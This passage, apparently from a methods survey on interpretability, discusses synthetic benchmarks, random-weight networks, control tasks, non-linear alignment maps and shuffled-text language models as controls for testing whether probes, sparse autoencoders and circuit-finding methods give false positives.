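Gupta and colleagues developed a stricter version that also replaces the unassigned components and penalises any change in the output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of replacement gave the right result on every validation example. The components inside a circuit are then positive controls for use, and those outside it are negative controls. The components outside the circuit may not be negative controls for decodability, because the penalty depends only on the output.

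The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than Tracr's do. The networks also responded more like ordinary ones when a circuit-finding method removed the components it had classified as unnecessary. But their gradients, which measure how the output responds to small internal changes, are unusually small, possibly because training continued until the networks reached 100% on both checks.

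In an earlier comparison, which relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, an intervention-based method (ACDC) and a gradient-based one (subnetwork probing) did about equally well. On the benchmark's known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The second comparison is more trustworthy because the right answer is known, but part of the gap may come from the unusual gradients of the benchmark's models. A different gradient method, which averages over several points, did about as well as ACDC.

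Setting components outside the circuit to zero also changed some outputs, even though replacing them with their average did not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely accurate, but note that many researchers already consider zeroing unreliable. A component that adds the same constant for every input would produce this pattern, even though it carries no information about the input.

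Each of these networks performs a single task, so it has too few variables to test sparse autoencoders, which are supposed to separate thousands. Researchers have instead tested sparse autoencoders on activations they generated directly.

### Sixteen thousand known directions

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator of artificial activations in which every concept, or feature, is a known direction. It works as follows:

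1. Draw 16,384 random directions in a space of 768 dimensions and push them slightly apart. There are about 21 features per dimension, so they can't all be at right angles. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.
2. Give each feature a firing probability, from 40% for the most common to 0.05% for the rarest.
3. Arrange 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. Each tree has one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and at most one child of the same parent can fire at a time. "Dog" and "bird", for example, could both be children of "animal".
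4. For each activation, draw the features that fire, with weak correlations between them, and apply the rules of the trees. On average, about 34 features fire.
5. Draw a strength for each firing feature, usually around 4 or 5, and scale a child's strength with its parent's.
6. Multiply each firing feature's direction by its strength, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

If *d* is a feature's direction, *c* its strength (zero when it does not fire) and *b* the offset, the activation is

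*a* = *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*.

The rules in step 3 would make children fire too rarely, so the generator raises the probability of drawing them. If a child should fire 5% of the time and its parent fires 20% of the time, the generator draws the child with probability 25%, further adjusted for competition between siblings.

The SAE receives only the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 dictionary entries, a quarter of the number of features, because they expect a real language model to have more features than any SAE has entries.

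### Two scores against the truth

SynthSAEBench scores the two halves of an SAE separately. The encoder calculates how active each dictionary entry is, and the decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its activity and adds up the results.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the decoder has the right directions. It pairs entries with features, using each at most once, to maximize the total cosine similarity, and then averages the similarity over the pairs. Suppose entry 1 has similarities of 0.9 with "dog" and 0.3 with "red", and entry 2 has 0.8 with "dog" and 0.5 with "red". Both entries are most similar to "dog", but only one can be paired with it. Pairing entry 1 with "dog" and entry 2 with "red" gives a total of 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the reverse pairing, so the MCC is 0.7.

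The F1 score measures whether the encoder activates entries at the right times. It compares each entry with the feature whose direction it matches best. If the "dog" feature fires in 100 of 1,000 activations and its matching entry is active in 120, including 90 of those 100, the entry's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.82 here. The benchmark averages F1 over all entries.

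Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five SAE designs. The best, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The information was therefore easy to extract, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

Another design, Matching Pursuit, reproduced the activations best but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while both scores fell, apparently because it was exploiting the overlaps between features instead of learning the features. If the features had been unknown, the researchers could have mistaken its low reconstruction error for evidence that it had learned them.

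### Testing the tests with an oracle

On a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers compare SAEs using indirect tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the tests in SAEBench, a widely used collection. Three of them can run on synthetic activations:

- Sparse probing predicts whether a concept is present from a small number of dictionary entries.
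- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) deletes the entries that matter most to a probe for one concept, and checks that this harms the probe more than it harms probes for related concepts.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on data in which two concepts always occur together, such as a profession and a gender. It then deletes the entries most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears.

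Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added four controls. Two had random weights, and a third had its decoder directions shuffled among the entries. The fourth was an oracle whose entries were the 4,096 most common features with their true strengths, so its MCC and F1 were both 1. The audit also included negative-control tasks on the 12,288 rarer features, which a dictionary of 4,096 entries was not expected to contain.

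A good test should rank the SAEs roughly by their true quality. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's score and MCC across the 35 trained SAEs, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. SCR has no negative-control task because the rarer features almost never fire together.

| Test | Entries used or deleted | Features in the dictionary | Features outside it |
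|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 (standard) | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 10 (standard) | 0.65 | – |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | – |

Sparse probing tracked MCC fairly well for features in the dictionary and much less well for the others. But it was poor at distinguishing good SAEs from better ones. With 16 entries, its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

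TPP had almost no correlation with MCC at its standard setting, and it correlated better on the features that the SAEs were not expected to contain. SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.65, but the perfect oracle scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle stores the unwanted concept in only one or two entries, so deleting ten also removes at least eight that the probe may need. That would fit with SCR's correlation turning negative when more entries are deleted.

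SCR's results also depended on how the synthetic data was generated. Chanin changed the generator in three ways and trained five new SAEs on each variant. SCR's correlation with MCC was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Chanin considers this difference too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But with only five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90, so neither figure is precise. The oracle result is stronger evidence against SCR, because the oracle is known to be perfect.

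Sparse probing was also sensitive to these changes. Its correlation on features outside the dictionary rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 in the same two variants. According to Chanin, a probe can detect such features through related entries once they fire often enough. The good result on the negative control therefore depended partly on the original generator.

Some of the controls also work on a real language model. Chanin shuffled the decoder of an SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because sparse probing uses only the encoder. SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Sparse probing, which did best on synthetic data, therefore missed a fault that SCR, the least reliable test, detected. An SAE with random weights still scored 0.744 on sparse probing, so a score in that range is no evidence that an SAE has learned anything.

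Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, and training runs on Gemma support this advice. When the tests deleted 500 entries, both scores fell as training continued, as if training had made the SAEs worse.

### Good reconstructions of the wrong features

The SAEs in SynthSAEBench have fewer entries than there are features, which could explain their failures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) removed this mismatch in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They generated activations from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones.

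When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs reconstructed the activations with an explained variance (R²) of around 70% but recovered almost none of the features. One, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so recovering them was possible.

In a more realistic version, some features fired about 6% of the time and others only a few times in a million. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. With the frequencies the researchers drew, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, which helps explain how an SAE can reproduce much of the activations while missing most of the features.

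Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again did best and Matryoshka did worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best, but they did not test plain TopK. The two groups used different training settings and scores. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the best match for each true feature, which penalises a dictionary with fewer entries than features. The ranking of methods can depend on the choice of score even when the true features are known.

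### Partly random SAEs on real activations

To see how much scores on the usual tests depend on learning, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real language models while keeping either the encoder or the decoder partly or wholly random. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions stayed random, while its thresholds and the decoder learned. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder could change, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The next section covers experiments that randomise the language model instead of the SAE.

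The table shows the results for BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that uses a single entry. The editing score measures whether changing the SAE's activities can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
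| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 and the fully trained SAE 0.90 on a test of how well a language model could describe what activates each entry. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that the usual tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

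The best baseline differs from one test to another, and none matches fully trained SAEs on all of them. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing but is far behind on editing. Across three layers in two language models, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also a weak negative control. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. These SAEs could therefore learn much about the features. The completely frozen versions are better controls, although the other half of each SAE still learned from the data. They show that random directions can reach a probing score of 0.69, so a score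 of 0.72 means little by itself.

TopK's partly frozen versions were also competitive with the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setting. But if the tests can't distinguish learned features from random ones, as they argue, similar scores on them can't show that TopK failed to find the real model's features.

### Why a failure counts for more than a success

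The creators of these controls mostly agree that failure on them is much stronger evidence than success. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs rely on the assumption that concepts are directions, which is true by construction in SynthSAEBench, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real language model. Gupta and colleagues make the same argument about methods that can't find the circuits in their small networks. A method that succeeds on the controls may still fail on real networks, which may have properties that nobody thought to include. Lindner and colleagues describe evaluations on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

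Failure on a synthetic task disqualifies a method only if the task is easier than the real one in every way that matters to that method. This is plausible for SynthSAEBench, where SAEs show several of the weaknesses they have on language models, including doing worse than ordinary probes. But a control can also be harder than the real task. The small gradients in InterpBench may handicap methods that would work on ordinary networks. In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, 3,200 random directions share only 100 dimensions, so a feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would need a billion features to reach even the SynthSAEBench figure. Lindner and colleagues add that some methods might depend on properties of real networks that compiled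 ones lack.

An experimenter can partly guard against this by checking that at least one method succeeds on the same control, which makes it less likely that the others failed because the task was impossible. TopK succeeded when all features were equally common, and the labelled probes succeeded on SynthSAEBench.

If the synthetic task is easier, the sensitivity measured on it is an upper limit for real networks, and the false-positive rate is a lower limit. The likelihood ratio measured on synthetic controls is therefore an upper limit on how strongly a positive result supports the claim that a real network contains the concept.

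## Networks with random weights

The easiest negative control to make is an untrained network with random weights and the same architecture as the target. Drawing random weights takes seconds, so an experimenter can make a hundred of these networks even when training one more would take too much compute. They have learned nothing, so nobody has to check whether they learned the concept. But their activations still preserve much of the input.

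### Random labels instead of random weights

A related control keeps the trained network and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang introduced this "control task" in 2019, and the Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains it. It addresses the worry that a probe may learn the task by itself. For example, a part-of-speech probe could identify each word from the activations and memorise during its own training that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well even if the network did not distinguish nouns from verbs.

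To build the control task, the experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task. If "dog" is tagged as an adverb, every occurrence of "dog" counts as an adverb. No network can have learned these tags beforehand, but a probe can memorise the tag for each word. If each occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, so the control would not measure memorising.

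Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose a linear probe gets 95% of the real tags and 65% of the random ones right, while a larger probe gets 96% and 90%. The linear probe's selectivity is 30 points and the larger probe's is 6. The larger probe's extra point of accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about the network, since that probe is also much better at memorising arbitrary tags.

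The Stanford NLP Group found this pattern in ELMo, an early language model. Replacing linear probes with small neural networks raised part-of-speech accuracy slightly but lowered selectivity considerably. Neural probes with 10 hidden units, instead of the usual few hundred or a thousand, kept high accuracy and were much more selective. The usual methods for reducing overfitting did not have this effect.

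Selectivity can also change how a comparison between layers is interpreted. Probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate at tagging parts of speech than probes on its second, but 5.4 points less selective, so they must have done 6 points better on the random tags. The first layer's advantage may come from representing parts of speech better, or from being closer to the input words and making them easier to identify. The Stanford NLP Group presents the second as a rival explanation that the data don't settle.

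In another comparison, a neural probe was about as accurate on a random baseline (97.1%) as on ELMo's second layer (97.0%), but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher on the second layer. Probes on that layer had less access to word identities, so they probably relied on something else that ELMo had learned.

Control tasks and random networks detect different errors. A probe that does well on a control task can memorise labels that have nothing to do with the network, while good results on a random network show that the real labels are easy to predict from activations that merely preserve the input. A control task of this kind also measures only how well a probe memorises labels for single words. To work out an Othello board, a probe has to combine dozens of moves. Its score on random labels for the names of the squares would not show how much of that calculation it can do, but its score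 on a random network gives a better idea.

### A grammatical pattern that nobody uses

A control task replaces the concept with an arbitrary one. An experimenter can also test for a concept that sounds real but does not exist. In linguistics, a construction is a pattern that pairs a form with a meaning, such as "let alone" in "not strong, let alone conclusive". Several studies have tested whether language models have learned particular constructions. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, asked what such a study would find if the linguist were wrong about the construction.

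Dunn and Eida collected 100 sentences for each of five ordinary clause types, such as the passive, and made up five names, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave GPT-4 one of these names, an example sentence and six more sentences of the same type, and asked which three were instances of the construction. To a linguist, all six were instances of the same construction, so there was no basis for choosing three. GPT-4 answered only a handful of times that none matched. Its choices were consistent in 90% to 95% of cases, whichever name the prompt used. Dunn and Eida conclude that the study would have confirmed a false hypothesis. They also report that a second method, based on the internal representations of sentences, produced constructions that people do not recognise.

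Part of that consistency may be automatic, because GPT-4 can't contradict itself about two sentences that appear together in only one prompt. With six sentences drawn at random from 100 in each of 100 prompts, about 86% of the pairs that appear together do so only once. Random choices could therefore look consistent too, so the percentages need to be compared with those from random choices. The near absence of "none" answers is a simpler problem, because a test that almost always returns "yes" can't support any construction, real or invented.

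### A hundred random networks at a time

Researchers used random weights as a control well before the current debate about language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, in which heat maps meant to explain an image classifier's decisions could still look plausible after they had randomised its weights. The paper also reports a small experiment in which 300 film-review sentences were run through a BERT with random weights. Several directions in the activations correlated, at the 5% level, with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe also predicted this better than guessing.

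A correction for multiple tests would remove the isolated correlations, as it did for the salmon, but it would not help with the probe, whose accuracy really is above chance. The paper therefore compared a trained network with 100 randomised copies in each of three experiments, probing them all and calculating p-values from the ranking, as described under "Designing and scoring a control study".

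| Concept and network | Randomised part | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Whole network | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech, BERT | Whole network | Every layer better | Only the middle layers better |
| Locations of places, Pythia-160m | All layers after the embeddings | Better from the embeddings onwards | Final layers clearly better |

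For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each sentence and trained linear probes on 1,000 labelled sentences. At the usual 5% level, a result that isn't significant means at least five of the 100 random networks did as well as BERT. Random networks can do well because even random word vectors differ from one word to the next, so the averaged activations still reflect which words the sentence contains. A probe can then learn that "wonderful" and "awful" predict the label, even though the network has learned nothing.

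BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The gap between BERT and the random networks widened in the later layers, although it never became significant. The probes may also have been too noisy to detect a real difference, since each had to fit 768 weights to 900 sentences. A positive control could test this by applying the same probes to a BERT fine-tuned to classify sentiment. If they could not distinguish that model from random networks, the negative result would be weak evidence about the original BERT.

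The paper also reports part-of-speech probes trained on the activations of single words from 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and BERT beat the random networks only in those layers. Its advantage over them was much smaller than its advantage over always guessing the most common tag. A probe on a random network can do well by recognising words and memorising their usual tags, which is the shortcut that a control task measures.

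The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160m represents where places are, using a probe that predicted latitude and longitude from the activations on a place's name. Here the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for words or parts of words before any other layer processes them, and randomised everything after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Place names carry clues to geography, and training had put some of those clues into the embeddings. After the random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline, and the paper concludes that the model learns to represent space beyond what the embeddings contain.

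The figure of 25 standard deviations overstates the case in two ways. First, it measures the gap in units of the variation between random networks, which can be very small, so the difference in R² may still be modest. Second, the random layers made locations harder to read than they were in the embeddings, lowering R² from 0.45 to 0.38. A network whose layers only copied the embeddings forward would therefore beat the random baseline, even though those layers had learned nothing about places. Later layers must also beat the embeddings to support the claim that they build a better map.

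### What untrained layers pass on

A random network's layers pass on information from the input, so a concept that the words reveal will also be readable from it. A trained network that does no better may therefore still contain the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this about parts of speech and says that the layers that failed the test may well contain the information. It argues that guessing is still the wrong baseline, because comparing a network with guessing mixes what the network computed with what was already in the input. The comparison should measure how much the trained network adds to the random one.

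As with the random Othello network, the reply is valid for the claim that training produced the concept, but not for the claim that the information is present.

The paper suggests choosing a concept that a linear probe can't read from the words alone. Random layers should then score low, which would make a high score from the trained network more informative. In the hidden Markov models of an earlier section, untrained networks did as well as trained ones when the symbols nearly revealed the hidden state. Random layers can also make a concept easier to decode, so the experimenter still has to measure their score.

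Random networks take so little compute to create that researchers can test many of them and estimate a false-positive rate much more precisely than with trained controls. A test that gives no false positives on 100 random networks has a false-positive rate of at most about 3% on networks of that kind. This limit does not apply to networks that have learned a lot about language but not the concept in question, which is usually the possibility that needs to be ruled out for a trained language model.

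### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found features that looked interpretable. They first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. The change shifts the criticism from the autoencoders to the scores that researchers use to judge them.

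The later title describes the problem better. This kind of interpretability score measures how well a person or, more usually, another language model can describe what activates a feature. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe, and random layers preserve the differences between words. The autoencoder may therefore have found a real pattern in the random network's activations, and the description of that pattern may be accurate. However, a high score does not show that the network learned the pattern or uses it. Korznikov and colleagues ran the reverse control, keeping the trained language model and randomising parts of the autoencoder.

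### Matching an algorithm to an untrained network

Interventions should be less likely to give false positives, because an untrained network hasn't learned to use a variable correctly even if its activations contain it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of what interventions can add. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting B changes nothing, which suggests that A alone produces the output, but deleting A changes nothing either, which suggests the same of B. An interchange intervention shows that both components affect the output. When the input is 0, replacing A's value with its value from an input of 1 changes the output to 1, and doing the same with B has the same result.

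In this example, the experimenter knows where to intervene, but in a real network a variable may be spread over many neurons, and the experimenter has to search for it. The usual approach, causal abstraction, starts from an algorithm that might describe the network. An invertible function called an alignment map translates a layer's activations into new coordinates, and the experimenter assigns some of these to a variable in the algorithm. An interchange intervention swaps those coordinates between two inputs and translates the result back into activations. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A search procedure trains the map to maximize this share.

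*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the map can be very complex. One of its tasks uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm's single variable records whether the giver is the first or second person named. Changing that variable should make the network choose the other name.

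With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models could not do the task at all, and even after full training only the two larger ones could. By the usual standard, this accuracy would count as evidence that the networks implemented the algorithm. They did not, so the result is a clear false positive for the claim that a network uses a variable.

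The map had presumably learned the task itself. It was a neural network trained on a million interventions, and it could recover the names and their order from the random Pythia model's activations. It then only had to change the activations so that the random network would rank one name above the other. For the smallest model, the map's training loss stayed flat for thousands of steps and then dropped suddenly, which would fit with the map having learned a solution at that point.

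### Why such a map always exists

Sutter and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect alignment map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The theorem makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
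3. From every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption excludes the random Pythia models, so their 100% score is an experimental result that the theorem does not cover. The second assumption is close to the result of Nikolaou and colleagues on language models, and Sutter and colleagues prove their own version of it for transformers with random weights. The third assumption can fail because some language models can never rank certain words first, but this seems rare in practice.

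The proof builds the map layer by layer. Only countably many activations can occur, while there are uncountably many real numbers, so the proof can give every activation new coordinates, each of which identifies it on its own. For example, the sentence about Juana and Kristi might get the coordinates (0.31, 0.58), and another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver, might get (0.72, 0.14). The first coordinate then stands for the algorithm's variable, and the second is unused.

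Swapping in the variable from the other sentence gives (0.72, 0.58). No sentence produces this pair, so the map can translate it back into any unused activation. The 0.58 identifies the original sentence and therefore its two names, while the 0.72 identifies the other sentence and therefore the new value of the variable. Together they determine the algorithm's output, "Kristi", and the map uses an activation that makes the network output "Kristi" too. The third assumption ensures that such an activation exists. Small changes to it don't alter the output, so there are always enough suitable activations left for every other swap.

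The map is in effect an infinite table of correct answers. The network must give each input a distinct activation and be able to produce each output, but it doesn't have to compute the algorithm's variable. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting and stress that the theorem doesn't show anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

In one of their experiments, on an algorithm that stores an exact copy of one of its inputs, a non-linear map trained on 1.28 million examples got no more than 55% of those same examples right. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it got over 99% of them right, because a map of limited size can memorise a small set of examples but not a large one.

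### What a linear map rules out

The construction fails if the alignment map has to be linear. Sutter and colleagues used linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. Let *h* be the activation for the original input and *s* the activation for the other one. Rotating both, swapping the chosen coordinates and rotating back gives

*h′* = *h* + *P*(*s* − *h*),

where *P* keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the chosen directions. Once the experimenter has fixed those directions, the formula determines the new activation for every pair of inputs. The map can no longer send each pair to a convenient place, so the network itself has to respond correctly to the change.

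Sutter and colleagues tested this on networks with a known algorithm. The task was to decide whether (*A* and *B*) or (*B* and *C*) is true, where each letter stands for a comparison between two inputs. One algorithm calculates "*A* and *B*" and "*B* and *C*" separately, then checks whether either is true. The other calculates "*A* or *C*", then checks whether that and *B* are both true. The two algorithms always give the same answer, so a network's outputs don't show which one it uses. They trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's variables there.

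Each network is a positive control for the algorithm it was trained on and a negative control for the other. With linear maps, the right algorithm scored almost perfectly from the second layer, while the wrong one scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. A network that ignored the swaps would score about 50%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%. Testing on networks with random weights would not have exposed this error, because both networks had learned the task and the error was about which algorithm they used.

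Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores each variable along fixed directions in its activations. Where this is false, a linear test can miss a variable that the network uses. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tasks, linear maps found the algorithm in the first two layers of a small network but did much worse in the third, while non-linear maps did almost perfectly in all three. Either the network changes to a non-linear code in its third layer, or the non-linear map does some of the calculation. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too can learn part of it.

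Random networks can help to choose a map, though they don't resolve the dilemma. Pythia-410M began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers scored almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, so its score didn't show what the network had learned. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training, and the linear map's score roughly tracked the network's progress. An experimenter could run each map on random networks and discard those that succeed.

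Changing the test data may be a better remedy. In the main experiment, the researchers trained and tested the map on different sentences that used the same names. When they tested it on new names, it failed on the random version of Pythia-410M but still scored perfectly on the trained one. A linear map also did reasonably well on the trained network. The new names removed the false positive without requiring the variable to be linear. This is one experiment on one model, and testing on new names would not necessarily expose a map that finds the wrong algorithm in a trained network, but new names are easy to add.

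### Choosing what to randomise

An experimenter using a randomised control has to choose which part of the system to randomise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the choice, because each version of the control answers a different question.

| Control | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Keep the trained embeddings and randomise the other layers | Do the later layers add anything to the word vectors? |
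| Randomise one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
| Use a partly trained version | When does the property appear, and does it appear before the behaviour that should need it? |
| Rotate the activations at random | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffle the labels | How well does the method score when the labels have no relation to the inputs? |
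| Give each word a random label | How much can the probe memorise? |

Most of these controls need no extra training. Rotating activations or randomising one block takes at most one more run of the network on the same inputs, which is little extra compute even for large models. Partly trained versions are available only if the developers saved and released them, as Pythia's developers did.

Some randomized controls are useless for some tests. A linear probe gets the same score after the network's activations are rotated, because its weights can be rotated to match, and the usual penalty on large weights doesn't prevent this. Every rotated copy would tie with the target, so the p-value would be 1 whatever the network had learned. The same rotation is informative for a test that examines one neuron at a time.

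Randomising one block has a different weakness, because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. If the score collapses, the block may have computed the concept, or the disruption may have damaged a concept that other layers compute. Randomising several blocks, one at a time, gives some idea of how much damage any disruption does.

Of these controls, a partly trained network is the most similar to the target, since it has realistic activations and has learned some of the statistics of language. It is also the most likely to contain the concept. Pythia-410M at 1,000 steps could not yet do the names task, but it may already have had some of the information the task needs. Such a network works better as one step in a graded series than as a negative control by itself.

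## Language models trained on shuffled text

A network with random weights differs from a trained language model in far more than the concept under test. A model trained on text with its words in random order is a closer negative control. It gets the same words and the same amount of training as an ordinary model, so it can learn which words are common and which tend to occur together, but it should not be able to learn the grammar that English expresses through word order. Unlike shuffling labels, as in a control task or the hidden Markov experiments, shuffling the training text changes what the network can learn.

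The experimenter then runs the concept test on sentences in their normal word order. The shuffled model is therefore a negative control for the claim that training produced a representation of syntax, but not for the claim that the activations contain information about syntax.

### What a shuffle removes

Shuffling the individual words of "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" might produce "bookshelf his cleans messy He very". The order no longer shows that "messy" describes the bookshelf. But the six words are still in one sentence, so a model can learn that "messy" and "bookshelf" tend to occur together. It can also learn a little grammar, because "He" occurs with "cleans" more often than with "clean".

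Shuffling short runs of words preserves more of the original word order than shuffling single words. For example, if "He cleans" and "very messy" are each kept together, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" might become "bookshelf very messy his He cleans". The subject still comes just before its verb, but "his" and "very messy" no longer come before the noun. Drawing every word at random from the whole corpus, in proportion to its frequency, also removes information about which words occur in the same sentence.

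### A probe that could not tell the models apart

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, used all three methods. They trained RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words, on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia. One version was trained on normal text, four on text with shuffled runs of one, two, three or four words, and another on randomly drawn words. They trained each version from three seeds, with 125 million parameters per model.

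The researchers first fine-tuned the models on standard language tasks with text in normal order. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the single-word shuffle lowered the average score by only 3.3 points and the four-word shuffle by 1.3, while random drawing lowered it by 18. Even on a test of paraphrases designed to require word order, the single-word model scored 89.7%, against 94.5% for the ordinary one. Fine-tuning had supplied some of the missing knowledge of word order. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning text too, the ordinary model's score on paraphrases fell to 72.0% and the single-word model's to 73.3%.

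They then tested the models for syntax without fine-tuning them. They trained probes to link each word to the word it depends on, such as "messy" to "bookshelf", and scored them by the share of words linked correctly. They also ran tests that fit no parameters and check whether the model gives the grammatical form of a word a higher probability than an ungrammatical one, for example "are" rather than "is" after "the shelves in the office". Guessing would score 50% on these tests. The table gives average scores in per cent, with the probes trained and tested on web text.

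| Training text | Nonlinear probe | Linear probe | Verb agreement in Wikipedia sentences | Constructed sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | 80.4 | 66.3 | 91.2 | 88.1 |
| Four-word runs shuffled | 78.0 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 70.7 |
| Two-word runs shuffled | 78.2 | 65.0 | 61.3 | 74.0 |
| Single words shuffled | 69.3 | 56.2 | 59.0 | 70.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 74.2 | 65.7 | 65.4 | 50.1 |

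The linear probe scored almost as well on models trained on randomly drawn words as on the ordinary ones. The three random-draw models, one per seed, had a mean score of 65.7 and a standard deviation of 7.4, so at least one must have scored 69.9 or higher. The three ordinary models had a mean of 66.3 and a standard deviation of 1.6, so none can have scored above 68.5. At least one random-draw model therefore beat every ordinary model, and any threshold that accepted an ordinary model would also have given a false positive.

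A more powerful parser hid the differences between the models. On newspaper text, it linked 95.4% of words correctly using the ordinary model, 95.9% using the single-word model and 95.8% using the random-draw model. Sinha and colleagues suspect that most of this accuracy came from the parser itself.

They concluded that word co-occurrence explains most of the benefit of pre-training, and that the probe results point to "possible deficiencies in how we test representations for syntactic information". They believed that tests without fitted parameters can reveal failures of syntax that fitted probes miss.

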